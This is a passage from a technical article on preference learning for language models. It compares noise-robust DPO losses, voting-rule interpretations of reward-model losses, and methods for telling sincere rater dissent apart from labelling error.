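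#### Estimating how much of the data is wrong

Hölder-DPO also produces an estimate of the contamination rate, with no clean data to check against. If flipped comparisons have no influence, training in effect matches the model to only the clean fraction of the data. Fujisawa and colleagues multiply the model by a scale factor ξ and solve for the value that fits best. Their formula simplifies to

ξ = mean of σ(m) × mean of σ(m)^γ / mean of σ(m)^(1+γ)

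and the estimated contamination rate is 1 − ξ. Suppose the fitted model gives 80% of the recorded choices a probability near 1 and the other 20% a probability near 0. Then ξ = 0.8 × 0.8/0.8 = 0.8, and the estimate is 20%. The algorithm flags that share of the dataset as mislabelled, beginning with the choices the model finds least probable.

The argument assumes that the true model gives flipped choices almost no probability. This is reasonable for arithmetic but fails on contested questions, where a flipped vote is an ordinary one. In a dataset where every pair has a sincere 70/30 vote and nobody made a mistake, the default loss fits each pair with certainty, so the estimate is 30% and the algorithm flags the whole minority. Even a model that matched every share exactly would give an estimate of 14%. When Fujisawa and colleagues applied the method to Anthropic's original HH dataset, they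 got about 25%.

#### The flipped-label experiments

For a controlled test, Fujisawa and colleagues had GPT2-large continue the openings of IMDb film reviews. They used a sentiment classifier to label which of two continuations was more positive. They dropped pairs whose scores differed by 0.1 or less, kept 10,000 for training and flipped between 10% and 40% of the labels. Hölder-DPO earned the highest average sentiment score at every flip rate. Its estimates of the share of flipped labels were accurate up to 20% and then levelled off. The next table shows their results with 40% of labels flipped, alongside the best fit to a 70/30 vote from the calculation above.

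| γ | Best fit to a 70/30 vote | Average sentiment score | Estimated flip rate | Flagged labels that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 0.898 | 25% | 64% |
| 2 | certainty | 0.942 | 24% | 93% |
| 4 | certainty | 0.945 | 31% | 89% |
| 6 | certainty | 0.956 | 41% | 83% |
| 8 | certainty | 0.947 | 44% | 79% |

The one setting that preserves vote shares did worst. This is to be expected here, because a single classifier supplied the correct labels, so every clean pair had a right answer. The result doesn't show which setting would do best if 30% of the clean labels had come from people with different taste.

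The second test trained two small models, Qwen-2.5-1.5B and Phi-2, on Golden HH's 42,500 training dialogues. GPT-4 compared their replies with the dataset's preferred ones. Hölder-DPO had the highest win rate with both models, and with Phi-2 it was the only method to pass 50%. It also found the flipped labels almost perfectly, but the dataset makes this unusually easy. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, a one-billion-parameter model trained with plain DPO on unflipped Golden HH predicted 98.9% of held-out choices, so the dataset contains hardly any disagreement that could be confused with error.

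For larger models, Fujisawa and colleagues used OASST1, a collection of 18,000 messages in 35 languages, and flipped 40% of the labels. The table gives the win rates, again with GPT-4 as the judge.

| Loss | Ministral-8B | NeMo-12B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.580 | 0.602 |
| Robust DPO | 0.574 | 0.599 |
| Dr. DPO | 0.606 | 0.620 |
| Hölder-DPO | 0.631 | 0.647 |

A lead of about five points over DPO is useful, but modest for data with 40% of its labels wrong. Plain DPO did better than one might expect given its unbounded loss.

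### Side by side in 2026

The papers that introduce these methods nearly always report that the new method performs best. Two comparisons from 2026 test several of the older methods on the same data, but each also introduces its own method, and neither includes Hölder-DPO among its main baselines.

Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, measured win rates against plain DPO over 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark. Robust DPO averaged 55.5%, Dr. DPO 50.3%, RE-PO 49.2% and ROPO 46.7%. ROPO averaged 59.6% when they trained only on UltraFeedback, a popular dataset, but it won just 12.7% of the time in its worst combination. The paper's own method averaged 60.5%. It uses the margin, rescaled as training proceeds, to divide each comparison's weight between "clean", "flipped" and "tied", and it trains on the flipped part with the preference label reversed.

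Luo and colleagues flipped UltraFeedback labels at random and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on them. Their method, RW-DPO, gives each comparison a weight from 1 (trust the label) through ½ (ignore it) to 0 (reverse it). They compared each resulting model with one trained by DPO on the unflipped labels, so a 50% win rate means that the flips did no net harm. They gave robust DPO and conservative DPO the true flip rate.

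| Method | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| Conservative DPO | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| Robust DPO | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

The methods in the first three rows rank as the single-pair calculation predicts, with conservative DPO behind plain DPO and robust DPO ahead of it. The results for the last two, PLC-DPO and RW-DPO, are harder to explain. Luo and colleagues knew which labels they had flipped, so they could check which pairs each method corrected. With 20% of labels flipped, 20% of PLC-DPO's correction went to flipped pairs, which is no better than chance. RW-DPO did about twice as well as chance, but it still flagged only 30% of the flipped labels, along with more than a tenth of the correct ones. Yet the two methods have nearly the same win rates, and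 both beat DPO even with no added flips. Much of the gain may therefore come from something other than finding wrong labels, perhaps just from gentler training.

Some errors in detecting flipped labels are unavoidable. Luo and colleagues prove that even someone who knew the true scores, and thought a flip as likely as not, would misjudge whether a single label was flipped with probability 1/(1 + exp(|d|)), where d is the difference between the two responses' true scores. For a pair that divides people 70/30, that probability is 30%. Finding every flip in a dataset of n comparisons requires true score differences of around log n. In their dataset of 19,852 comparisons, people would have to favor one response by odds of about 20,000 to 1 in every pair.

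Tests like these can't reveal harm to dissenting raters, because the data contain almost no such raters. UltraFeedback's labels come from AI feedback. Fujisawa and colleagues removed the pairs that were close to tied from the IMDb data before flipping any labels, and Xu and colleagues did the same with UltraFeedback. When the clean data have one right answer per pair and the experimenter adds the errors, a loss that ignores the minority labels is almost always ignoring errors. The scoring can't reveal this harm either, because both 2026 comparisons relied mainly on one reward model as the judge.

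Win rates can fall only slightly even when a model becomes much worse at matching the majority's preferences. In Xu and colleagues' UltraFeedback test, flipping 40% of the training labels cut DPO's accuracy on held-out labels from 68% to 52%, close to the 50% expected by chance, while its win rate fell only from 67% to 64%.

Cho and colleagues ran one check against real human disagreement, on MultiPref, a dataset with several raters per pair. The average weight that their method gave to "tied" was 0.081 on unanimous pairs, 0.090 on pairs that divided the raters and 0.100 on pairs that most raters called a tie. The order is right, but the differences are tiny. On pairs that divided the raters, the method still put 91% of the weight, on average, on the recorded choice being either correct or backwards.

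## Voting rules and the strength of preferences

The best fits so far each covered a single pair of replies. A reward model usually has to score many replies to the same prompt (InstructGPT's raters ranked up to nine), and sometimes no single set of scores can fit the votes on every pair. Voting theory has several rules for settling such conflicts, and different losses correspond to different rules.

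Suppose the café question gets a third reply, a refusal to discuss personal finances. Five raters rank the three replies. Three put the blunt reply first, the cautious one second and the refusal last. The other two dislike bluntness so much that they would rather get no advice, so they rank the cautious reply first, the refusal second and the blunt reply last. In head-to-head votes, the blunt reply beats each of the others by 3 to 2, and the cautious reply beats the refusal by 5 to 0.

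- The Borda rule gives a reply one point each time a rater ranks it above another reply. The cautious reply gets 7 points, the blunt one 6 and the refusal 2.
- The Copeland rule counts how many other replies each one beats by majority vote. The blunt reply beats two, the cautious reply one and the refusal none.
- The Kemeny rule looks for the whole ranking that contradicts the fewest individual comparisons. Blunt, cautious, refusal contradicts 4 of the 15. Cautious, blunt, refusal contradicts 5.

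Borda therefore picks the cautious reply, while Copeland and Kemeny pick the blunt one. A reply that beats every other head to head is a Condorcet winner, and Copeland and Kemeny always choose it when there is one. Borda doesn't always, because it also counts how low the dissenters rank the majority's favourite. With these two rankings, the blunt reply wins under Borda only if more than two thirds of raters favour it. Nobody ranks the refusal first, but if it were removed, the blunt reply would win by 3 to 2 under all three rules.

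### Why logistic loss ranks as Borda does

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that logistic loss puts replies in Borda order if the developer compares all pairs equally often and every reply can have any score. The proof starts from the balance of pulls. If a share p(a, c) of raters prefer reply a to reply c, their comparisons push a's score up with a net force of p(a, c) − σ(r(a) − r(c)). At the best fit these forces cancel for every reply:

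sum over c of σ(r(a) − r(c)) = sum over c of p(a, c)

The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for a, and the right side is the number a actually got, which is its Borda score divided by the number of raters. If the model scores a higher than b, it predicts that a is more likely than b to beat each opponent, so a has more predicted wins. Since the two sides are equal, a also has more actual wins, so the model's scores rank the options in the same order as their Borda scores.

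For the five raters, the fitted score of the cautious reply is 0.31 above the blunt reply's and 1.55 above the refusal's. The model therefore gives the blunt reply a 42% chance of being chosen over the cautious one, although 60% of raters chose it. Logistic loss reproduces the raters' vote shares when it is fitted to a single pair, but no three scores can reproduce all three shares here. Matching the unanimous vote would require an infinite gap between the cautious reply and the refusal, while matching the two 60/40 votes would require the blunt reply to score 0.41 above each of them, which would make their scores equal.

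Squared loss also ranks replies in exactly the Borda order, because the scores that minimize it are proportional to each reply's average lead over its opponents. Hinge loss is convex too, but it gives the blunt and cautious replies equal scores here, so convexity alone doesn't produce the Borda order.

Equal sampling of pairs is a restrictive assumption. If the developer collects more than twice as many comparisons of the blunt and cautious replies as of each of the other pairs, the logistic fit ranks the blunt reply first. If each prompt comes with only two replies, as in many preference datasets, Borda and majority vote agree within the prompt, but they can still disagree when the model generalizes from one prompt to another.

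### Losses that count contradictions

*Differential Voting* (An et al., January 2026) aims to make the voting rule a deliberate choice. Its Soft Kemeny loss is the sigmoid loss with an adjustable temperature τ, σ(−m/τ). As τ approaches 0, each comparison adds 1 to the loss if the model contradicts it and 0 if it doesn't, so the total becomes the number of contradicted comparisons, which Kemeny's rule minimises.

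When every reply has its own free score, the loss leads to Kemeny's ranking even without lowering τ. Adding independent Gumbel noise to each score produces a random ranking, and the probability that one reply ranks above another is σ of their score gap. The total sigmoid loss is therefore the average number of contradictions in this random ranking. No random mixture of rankings can have a lower average than the best single ranking, which is Kemeny's. The scores can approach that ranking by spreading further apart.

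For Copeland, An and colleagues propose

−tanh[k(σ(m/τ) − ½)] + (λ/2)m²

The first term rewards a win but levels off quickly, so a large win counts little more than a small one. The second term penalises large margins, which keeps the scores finite. The paper proves that the loss favours the majority's choice on a single pair, and that a count of wins under the model's own scores approaches a Copeland count. Neither result shows that the model ends up with the Copeland ranking of the raters' votes. As k grows, the first term also adds a fixed penalty for each comparison the scores contradict, so apart from the second term, the loss approaches Kemeny's objective. The Copeland and Kemeny rules agree on the winner whenever there is a Condorcet winner, but they can differ when majority preferences form a cycle.

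An and colleagues ran their experiments on synthetic preferences over five, seven or nine alternatives, without human raters or a language model. They fitted one free score to each alternative and compared the resulting rankings with those from the classical rules. Logistic loss often missed the Condorcet winner when the votes came from a mixture of groups, while Soft Kemeny stayed much closer to Kemeny's best ranking.

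They also give little information about how long training takes to reach the intended rule. When all scores start out equal, every smooth loss has the same slope on every comparison, so the first step moves each score in proportion to its lead in the Borda count. In the café electorate, the sigmoid loss at first puts the cautious reply ahead. Everyone in that electorate prefers the cautious reply to the refusal, and the blunt reply takes the lead only after the gap between those two scores has grown large enough that their comparison has much less effect on training. A developer who uses Kemeny's loss may therefore get the Borda winner if training stops early.

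### A unanimous preference the model reverses

A reward model also can't set each reply's score freely, because it computes scores from features of the text. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) shows how much this can matter. In its setting, a reply's score is a weighted sum of its features, and each rater ranks replies by a similar sum with their own weights. The paper sets out two requirements for the model. Unanimity, which economists call Pareto optimality, requires the model to rank one reply above another if every rater does. Pairwise majority consistency requires the model to output the ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, if such a ranking exists and the model can express it.

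The paper proves that no convex loss of the usual kind, including the logistic, exponential and hinge losses, guarantees either property. Its counterexample has six replies, but four are enough. Each reply has two features, bluntness and accuracy.

| Reply | Bluntness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 2 | 1 |
| Mild | 1 | 1 |
| Vague | 0 | 0 |
| Vague, revised | −0.01 | 0.01 |

Two thirds of raters give bluntness a weight of 1 and accuracy a weight of 3, while the other third give them weights of −1 and 0.5. Everyone prefers the revised vague reply to the original, but the two groups disagree about every other pair. When a linear model learns from all six pairs with logistic loss, its best weights are about 0.33 for bluntness and 0.21 for accuracy. The revision is slightly more accurate and slightly less blunt than the original, so with these weights the model ranks it lower.

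The disputed pairs largely determine the model's only two weights. The unanimous pair has very little effect on them because its replies differ by only a hundredth of a point on each feature. The same example also violates majority consistency, since a linear model could reproduce the larger group's ranking, which agrees with the majority on every pair. If each reply's score could be set independently, logistic loss would respect the unanimous vote, because a reply that everyone ranks higher always has the higher Borda score.

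Ge and colleagues tried penalising the model only for contradicting majorities. This restores majority consistency for essentially any loss that rises with the size of the contradiction. It doesn't restore unanimity, and they prove that no linear rule that uses only the majority's choice in each pair can. Even Kemeny's rule loses unanimity when restricted to rankings that a linear model can express. The rule they propose has both properties. It fills the ranking from the top, choosing for each place the reply with the highest Copeland score among those that some set of weights could put there, and it excludes any ranking that reverses a unanimous preference. It solves a series of small linear programs to do this, so a developer couldn't simply use it as the loss in existing training code.

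Making the reward model larger doesn't guarantee a fix. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) show in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* that unanimity can still fail for strictly convex losses such as the logistic. This can happen with only three raters, whether the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree or a neural network with one hidden layer of any fixed width and bounded parameters.

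However, the counterexamples grow with the model. Degree 1 needs 4 replies, degree 3 needs 14, and degree 10 needs 112. The failure occurs when a model is too small to fit the disagreements it is given, so how often it happens in practice depends on the data. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that the failure extends to transformers of any fixed design.

They also try changing the data instead of the model. Suppose that the feature differences between compared replies point in every direction equally often and all have the same length. A linear reward trained with a suitable convex loss then satisfies unanimity, even for pairs outside the training data, as long as at least two raters have different tastes. Each rater's loss here depends only on the length of the model's weight vector and its angle to the rater's own vector, and it falls as that angle shrinks. If the model reversed a unanimous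 preference, rotating its weight vector could bring it closer to every rater's vector at once and lower every rater's loss, so the original weights couldn't have been the best fit.

Real comparisons are much less uniform than this. Unanimity can fail if only the directions are uniform, but a developer can equalise the lengths by rescaling. Making the directions uniform may require reweighting comparisons or collecting new ones.

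Majority consistency fails even with the ideal data, but Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that it is desirable in that case. If raters fall into two camps, majority consistency forces the model to switch entirely from the first camp's weights to the second's when the first camp's share of raters drops from 51% to 49%. A developer may well prefer a mixture that shifts gradually with the size of the camps.

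Hollender and Kraiczy treat the "voters" mainly as written principles, such as helpfulness and honesty, because large groups of human raters rarely agree unanimously. If one response is better under every principle but the model ranks another above it, differences among the principles can't justify that ranking.

### What rankings leave out

The five raters' rankings don't record how much better the first choice is than the second. Suppose the three who favour bluntness value the blunt reply at 1, the cautious reply at 0.9 and the refusal at 0, while the other two value the cautious reply at 1, the refusal at 0.5 and the blunt reply at 0. The cautious reply has the highest average value, 0.94 against 0.60 for the blunt one. But if the three value the cautious reply at only 0.2, and the two value the refusal at 0.9 and the blunt reply at 0.8, the blunt reply has the highest average, 0.92 against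 0.52 for the cautious one. The rankings are the same in both cases, so a rule that uses only rankings must choose the same reply in both, and in at least one case that reply won't have the highest average value.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this impossibility for comparison data in general. They also show that logistic loss does order replies by their average value if the variation between raters follows the same random distribution independently for every reply. That assumption is more realistic for small differences in taste than for divisive replies, since raters by definition disagree more about those.

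Borda scores contain some information about the strength of preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a reply's Borda score is its average percentile across raters, where each rater's percentile is the share of other replies they rank below it. A rater can't lower a reply's score any further than by ranking it last, however much harm the reply does.

The paper's example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most users come from high-income families and mildly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, an American aid programme for low-income students. A few users need the information to afford college at all. Training on all these users' comparisons teaches the chatbot to leave out the grants, even though including them has the higher average value. The paper does not argue from this that stronger preferences should always count for more, and it warns that catering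 to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

### How logistic fitting discounts strong preferences

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, work out how much weight each rater gets. Let x be the difference between two replies' features, u a rater's weights and b the fitted weights. The rater picks the first reply with probability σ(x·u), where x·u is the weighted sum of the feature differences. At the best logistic fit,

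average of σ(x·b) × x = average of σ(x·u) × x

where the left side averages over comparisons and the right side over comparisons and raters. If x has a Gaussian distribution with a mean of zero, an identity called Stein's lemma replaces σ on both sides by its slope, and the equation becomes

b is proportional to the average over raters of w(u) × u, with w(u) = average of σ(x·u)(1 − σ(x·u))

The weight w(u) is the average variance of the rater's choices. A rater who nearly always makes the same choice on a given pair has low variance, so raters with strong preferences get less weight than hesitant ones.

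As with Huber's clipping, a rater's influence on the fit grows with the strength of their preferences only up to a certain point, then levels off. The rater's weight shrinks to zero as their preferences strengthen, but it multiplies a vector u that grows just as fast. Aouad and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that in the limit the fit ignores the raters who care most. If a typical pair of replies differs in value by 1 for one rater and by 10 for another, their weights are about 0.21 and 0.039, so their contributions are 0.21 and 0.39. The second rater cares ten times as much and has 1.9 times the influence.

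The limit can still reverse the result. In the paper's simplest example, the model scores one option against a neutral alternative worth 0 to everyone. Suppose 70% of people gain 1 from the option and 30% lose 10. The average is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 10 = −2.3, so on average people are much better off without it. Those who gain choose the option with probability σ(1) = 0.73, and those who lose almost never choose it. The recorded share choosing the option is therefore 0.7 × 0.73 = 0.51, just over half, so the fitted score is positive, at about 0.05. The score would be the same if the 30% lost 1,000 instead of 10.

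Most of this comes from the choices themselves. A person who would lose 10 from an option already rejects it 99.995% of the time, so a larger loss can barely change their choices. Reweighting these comparisons therefore cannot show whether the loss was 10 or 1,000.

### The sign estimator

Aouad and colleagues propose replacing logistic loss with a count of the comparisons that the scores contradict. They choose the scores that minimise this count, which is also Kemeny's objective. Since the count has no useful slope, they train with a smooth version, which is the sigmoid loss up to a constant. Two groups of researchers thus recommend nearly the same loss, one to follow the majority and the other to maximise average utility.

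The two goals coincide if we assume that people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average. One reply then gets more than half of the choices exactly when its average utility is higher, much as the median of a symmetric distribution equals its mean. On a single pair, logistic loss would also identify the reply with the higher average utility, but the sign estimator has an advantage when pairs share parameters.

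An example from the paper has two groups of equal size, with weights (2, −1) and (0, 1), so the average is (1, 0). The first group has the stronger preferences, and logistic fitting discounts them. The fitted weights point about 13 degrees away from the average, by the formula for w(u). The sign estimator recovers the average's direction given enough data, but its error bound shrinks only with the cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving the bound takes about eight times as many.

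The 70/30 example violates the assumption because 70% of people are 3.3 above the average of −2.3 and 30% are 7.7 below it. The recorded share is still 51%, so the sign estimator also ranks the harmful option higher. Training on this pair alone with the sigmoid loss would make that ranking certain, whereas logistic loss would leave the two options nearly tied.

Aouad and colleagues tested the sign estimator on 200 simulated people, or "digital twins", each built from one person's answers to about 500 survey questions. They had GPT-4o-mini estimate how likely each twin would be to prefer one reply over the other in 43,834 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data. They then fitted a weight vector to each twin and treated the average vector as the truth. The logistic fit's vector was 63 degrees away from this average, and the sign estimator's was 41 degrees away. The logistic fit ranked about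 12% of pairs differently from the average utility, compared with about 8% for the sign estimator. When the researchers increased the variance of the twins' utilities twelvefold, these shares rose to 18% and 11%.

This is encouraging, particularly because the twins' utilities didn't have to meet the symmetry assumption. But one language model simulated every rater, and on a typical pair two twins' probabilities differed by only about ten percentage points. The test is therefore better evidence about mild variation in taste than about a minority with a great deal at stake. Exaggerating the twins' differences doesn't fix this, because it multiplies everyone's deviations by the same factor rather than giving one small group a much larger stake.

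### The price of knowing only choices

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much average utility a training method can lose. A method's distortion is the highest average utility that any allowed policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the policy the method produces, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 1 means the method always matches the best allowed policy, and a distortion of 5 means people might get only a fifth of the average utility that was possible. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and a person prefers reply a to reply b with probability σ(κ(u(a) − u(b))). A larger κ makes people more likely to choose the reply with higher utility.

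When each person supplies only one comparison, it can be proved that no method guarantees a distortion below about κ/2, even with unlimited data. For κ = 10, the bound is about 5. For example, suppose just under 5% of people value reply A at 1 and every other reply at 0, while the rest value A at 0 and every other reply at 0.01. The first group almost always chooses A, and the rest reject it only slightly more often than not, so every vote splits 50/50. The data therefore can't distinguish A from the other replies, although its average utility is five times as high.

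| Method | Worst-case distortion |
|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per person | at least about κ/2 |
| Nash learning | about κ/2 |
| Borda, or RLHF free to leave the reference model | between about κ and κ²/4 |
| RLHF held near the reference model | can grow exponentially with κ |

Nash learning looks for a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons, on average, against every other policy within the same distance of the reference model, and it does this without fitting scores. If there were no distance limit, it would choose the blunt reply in the café electorate, since no alternative beats that reply.

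The exponential bound for RLHF, which also covers DPO, comes from a mismatch between the comparisons and the reference model. Suppose nearly all comparisons involve a popular reply C that the reference model rarely produces. Replies A and B both usually lose to C, but B has a few passionate supporters and loses slightly less often, so it gets a higher score than A. The divergence penalty keeps the policy away from C, so the policy favors B, even though most people prefer A and A's average utility is far higher. Gölz and colleagues show that the distortion can be unbounded for a given κ if the developer chooses the two replies in a pair jointly instead of drawing each independently.

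These are worst-case results for populations constructed to produce them. The paper leaves open whether RLHF does as badly when the comparisons come from the reference model itself.

### Three ideals and the losses that serve them

These results reflect at least three ideas of how a model should treat people who disagree. A utilitarian wants the reply with the highest average utility. A majoritarian wants the reply that wins head-to-head votes. Someone who values consensus wants a reply that few people find unacceptable, even if it isn't most people's favourite.

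| Ideal | Choice in the café electorate | Loss that comes closest |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | depends on how strongly the raters feel | squared loss on numerical ratings, or sigmoid loss on comparisons if utilities are symmetric |
| Majoritarian | blunt | sigmoid loss |
| Consensus | cautious | logistic or squared loss, with many replies compared equally often |

Logistic loss matches consensus only loosely. If four of the five raters favoured bluntness, rather than three, Borda would choose the blunt reply even though the remaining rater puts it last. The result also depends on which replies are compared, so a developer could change it by adding or removing a refusal that nobody wants.

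The majoritarian ideal is the best match, and it doesn't require comparing one person's gain with another's loss. In the 70/30 example, it accepts the option that makes 30% of people lose ten times what the others gain. Logistic and sigmoid loss also favour that option, but a utilitarian or anyone looking for consensus would reject it.

To follow the utilitarian ideal, a developer needs evidence of how strong each preference is, which ratings can provide but a single choice doesn't. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that squared loss on reported utilities recovers their average exactly, whatever the mix of raters. But this brings back the weaknesses of the mean. Raters may use the scale differently, and a single careless score can change the mean a lot.

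## Whether dissent can be told from error

Under any of these ideals, a developer should count sincere votes but not mistaken ones. However, the two kinds of vote look identical in the data for a single pair of replies.

### Two worlds with the same votes

Each of the hundred raters who compared the blunt and cautious replies to the café question chose once, and the dataset doesn't record who chose what. The argument that no loss function can separate dissent from error starts from these two facts.

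1. Perhaps 70% of people prefer the blunt reply, 30% prefer the cautious one, and nobody makes a mistake. Any recorded choice then favours caution with probability 0.3.
2. Perhaps everyone prefers the blunt reply, but each rater clicks the wrong button with probability 0.3. Any recorded choice again favours caution with probability 0.3.
3. Both worlds therefore produce any given dataset with the same probability, however many raters take part.
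4. The raters affect training only through the dataset, so no loss can give the right answer in both worlds.

The right share for the blunt reply is 70% if the disagreement is dissent and 100% if it is all slips. A fitted share of 85% is 15 points off in both cases, and any other share is further off in one of them. Adding raters wouldn't reduce this error. To do better, the developer has to assume something about how mistakes arise or collect more information than one anonymous choice per rater.

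Even a modest assumption can help a lot, such as that slips are equally common on every pair. Suppose a pair about a simple sum splits 98 to 2. The slip rate is then at most 2%, because any sincere votes for the losing side would mean fewer slips. At that rate, true support for caution on the café question is at least 29%, and nearly all of the thirty votes are sincere. Developers can plant such questions among the real ones to check for slips. But people probably slip more often on two long, similar replies than on a sum, in which case the check questions underestimate the slips in the café votes.

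### When an improbable vote counts as a wrong one

Hölder-DPO makes the stronger assumption that flipped choices are very improbable under a model that matches the true preferences. Specifically, Fujisawa and colleagues assume that the average of σ(m)^γ over flipped comparisons is close to zero for such a model.

This is easy to check on a single pair. Let p be the true share of the majority, and let flips hit every rater equally often. A flipped majority vote has probability 1 − p under the true model, and a flipped minority vote has probability p. At the default setting, γ = 2, the average over flipped votes is

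p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

The table compares this with the same average over correctly recorded votes, and with the value for a single sincere minority vote.

| True split | Flipped votes | Correct votes | A sincere minority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99/1 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.0001 |
| 90/10 | 0.09 | 0.73 | 0.01 |
| 70/30 | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| 50/50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The assumption holds well at a 99/1 split, but at 70/30 flipped votes average more than half the value of correct ones. A sincere dissenting vote for caution has a value of 0.09, less than half the average for flipped votes, so it looks more like an error than the average flipped vote does. This happens because some flips turn a minority vote into a majority vote, which looks normal. The model's probability for a choice measures how rare the choice is, and a rare choice may be a mistake or a sincere but unusual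 view.

#### What the flagged comparisons looked like

Fujisawa and colleagues inspected the comparisons behind their 25% estimate for Anthropic's HH ("helpful" and "harmless") dataset. In many of them, both replies gave the user some help with a request that a model should refuse.

Fujisawa and colleagues print two examples in which they think the rater marked down the more informative reply, which they call a label flip "from a helpfulness perspective". In one, a user asks where to hide a camera or tracker among someone's things, and the rater prefers a vague suggestion to use the person's own belongings over a reply that describes building a replica of a common object with a camera inside. In the other, a user asks how to take cocaine at a party, and the rater rejects the reply that offers pictures and a video.

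From a harmlessness perspective, the raters chose correctly. Someone choosing between two bad answers to a would-be stalker can sensibly pick the less useful one. These two comparisons show a conflict between the dataset's two aims. Two examples can't show how much of the 25% is like this, but the researchers describe the pattern as consistent, and random misclicks wouldn't produce it.

The 25% estimate also depends on the setting γ, as the estimates in the film-review experiment did. In a direct check, Min and colleagues had people re-examine 100 random comparisons from the helpfulness part of the dataset. The reviewers judged 13 mislabelled, 69 correct and 18 ties. If the recorded choices on ties are random, about half of those 18 would also contradict any fixed ranking, bringing the total to about 22. So the two estimates may be closer than they look, but then a good part of the "mislabelled"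 data would be pairs with no right label.

As judged by GPT-4, removing the flagged comparisons improved every method that Fujisawa and colleagues tested, and plain DPO on the cleaned data beat Hölder-DPO on the original data. But GPT-4's verdicts reflect a single set of preferences, so training on data with less disagreement should improve the results whether the removed comparisons were errors or sincere dissent.

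Sometimes an improbable vote is an error. *Robust Preference Optimization* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presented an early draft of RE-PO, and the later version of the paper includes a case in which the prompt asked for only a number from 1 to 14. The chosen reply gave the right number, then added a long series of invented problems and solutions, some of them wrong. The rejected reply gave the number and a short explanation. RE-PO put the probability that the label was correct at 3.7%. Readers can tell from the prompt which reply is better without relying on the model's estimate, whereas nothing in the camera example determines whether helpfulness or harmlessness should come first.

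### Asking twice

The simplest extra information is a second answer from the same rater. Suppose every rater sees the café pair again a month later, having forgotten it. The next table gives the expected results in three scenarios that all produce a 70/30 vote when each rater answers once.

| Two answers | All prefer blunt, 30% slips | 75/25 preference, 10% slips | 70/30 preference, no slips |
|---|---|---|---|
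| Blunt both times | 49% | 61% | 70% |
| One of each | 42% | 18% | 0% |
| Cautious both times | 9% | 21% | 30% |

If 30% of raters disagree with the majority and every rater answers the same question again, about 9% (0.3 × 0.3) should disagree both times if the cause is pure error, compared with 30% if it is stable dissent. With a hundred raters, chance moves these percentages by only a few points, so repeating the question once is enough to tell these two extreme cases apart.

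It also measures the mixtures. If slips are independent and have rate ε, a share c = 2ε(1 − ε) of raters will change their answer, so

ε = (1 − √(1 − 2c)) / 2

In the middle column, c is 18%, which gives ε = 10%, the flip rate that robust DPO requires in advance. In the same column, a single vote for caution is sincere with probability 75%, and two in a row are sincere with probability 96%.

#### Stable mistakes and unstable preferences

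Repeating a question separates stable answers from unstable ones, but it does not fully separate dissent from error. A rater who misunderstood the instructions and always picks the worse reply will give the same wrong answer twice. If 30% of raters did this, the results would match the last column exactly.

An unstable answer can also be sincere. Suppose all hundred raters lean weakly towards bluntness, each choosing it seven times in ten depending on their mood and what they noticed first. Their answers would match the first column, the one for pure error. Taken literally, the Bradley-Terry model also describes the vote this way, since it gives every rater the same scores and treats each choice as partly random. More repetitions can't distinguish a weak preference from a 30% slip rate, because both predict the same frequencies for any number of answers.

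Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, take up both problems. They argue that developers should ask whether an answer reflects a preference at all before asking how to combine answers. Their evidence comes partly from decades of survey research, in which people often answered political questions almost at random when asked again months later. They distinguish four kinds of response:

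- a non-attitude, where the person has no preference but answers anyway
- a constructed preference, which the person puts together on the spot from whatever seems important at the time
- a measurement artefact, such as a misread task
- a genuine preference, which may still be weak

They accept that training on a weak preference can be reasonable if someone would choose one reply in, say, 75% of contexts. They also accept that consistency checks miss people who read the question differently. A rater who takes "helpful" to mean "informative" and another who takes it to mean "emotionally supportive" can both be consistent while answering different questions. Interviews, or a statistical test for items that work differently in different groups, might reveal this, but repeating the same question to each rater can't.

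#### How much raters change their minds

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent ratings in PRISM and in PluriHarms, where 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. In PRISM, when the same person rated two nearly identical exchanges, the scores differed by at least 15 points 20% of the time. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, when the same person rated two prompts with the same meaning, the scores differed by more than 30 points 17% of the time. One person rated a request for help disabling a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

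The team then sorted 44 exact repeats from PRISM into their four categories. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artefacts and 1 as a genuine preference. These proportions don't describe raters in general, because the researchers had selected the 44 for having large gaps. The sorting is also partly circular. They report that the type of content strongly predicted the category, but they distinguished non-attitudes from constructed preferences mainly by whether the content gave people anything to have a preference about.

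Ghafouri and colleagues' most important result is that removing the most inconsistent raters from PluriHarms reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of the raters scored prompts about 13 points higher for harm than the other half, so filtering for consistency made the panel stricter. They take this as evidence that inconsistency isn't harmless noise that averages out.

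It is equally good evidence that a consistency filter favors some views over others. A rater who scores almost everything near 100 has less room to be inconsistent than one who uses the whole scale. Some of the raters the filter removed may have been careless, while others may have held a more permissive view and expressed it less consistently. The researchers acknowledge that whether the filter would lead to a better reward model is an open question.

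### Who disagrees, where and why

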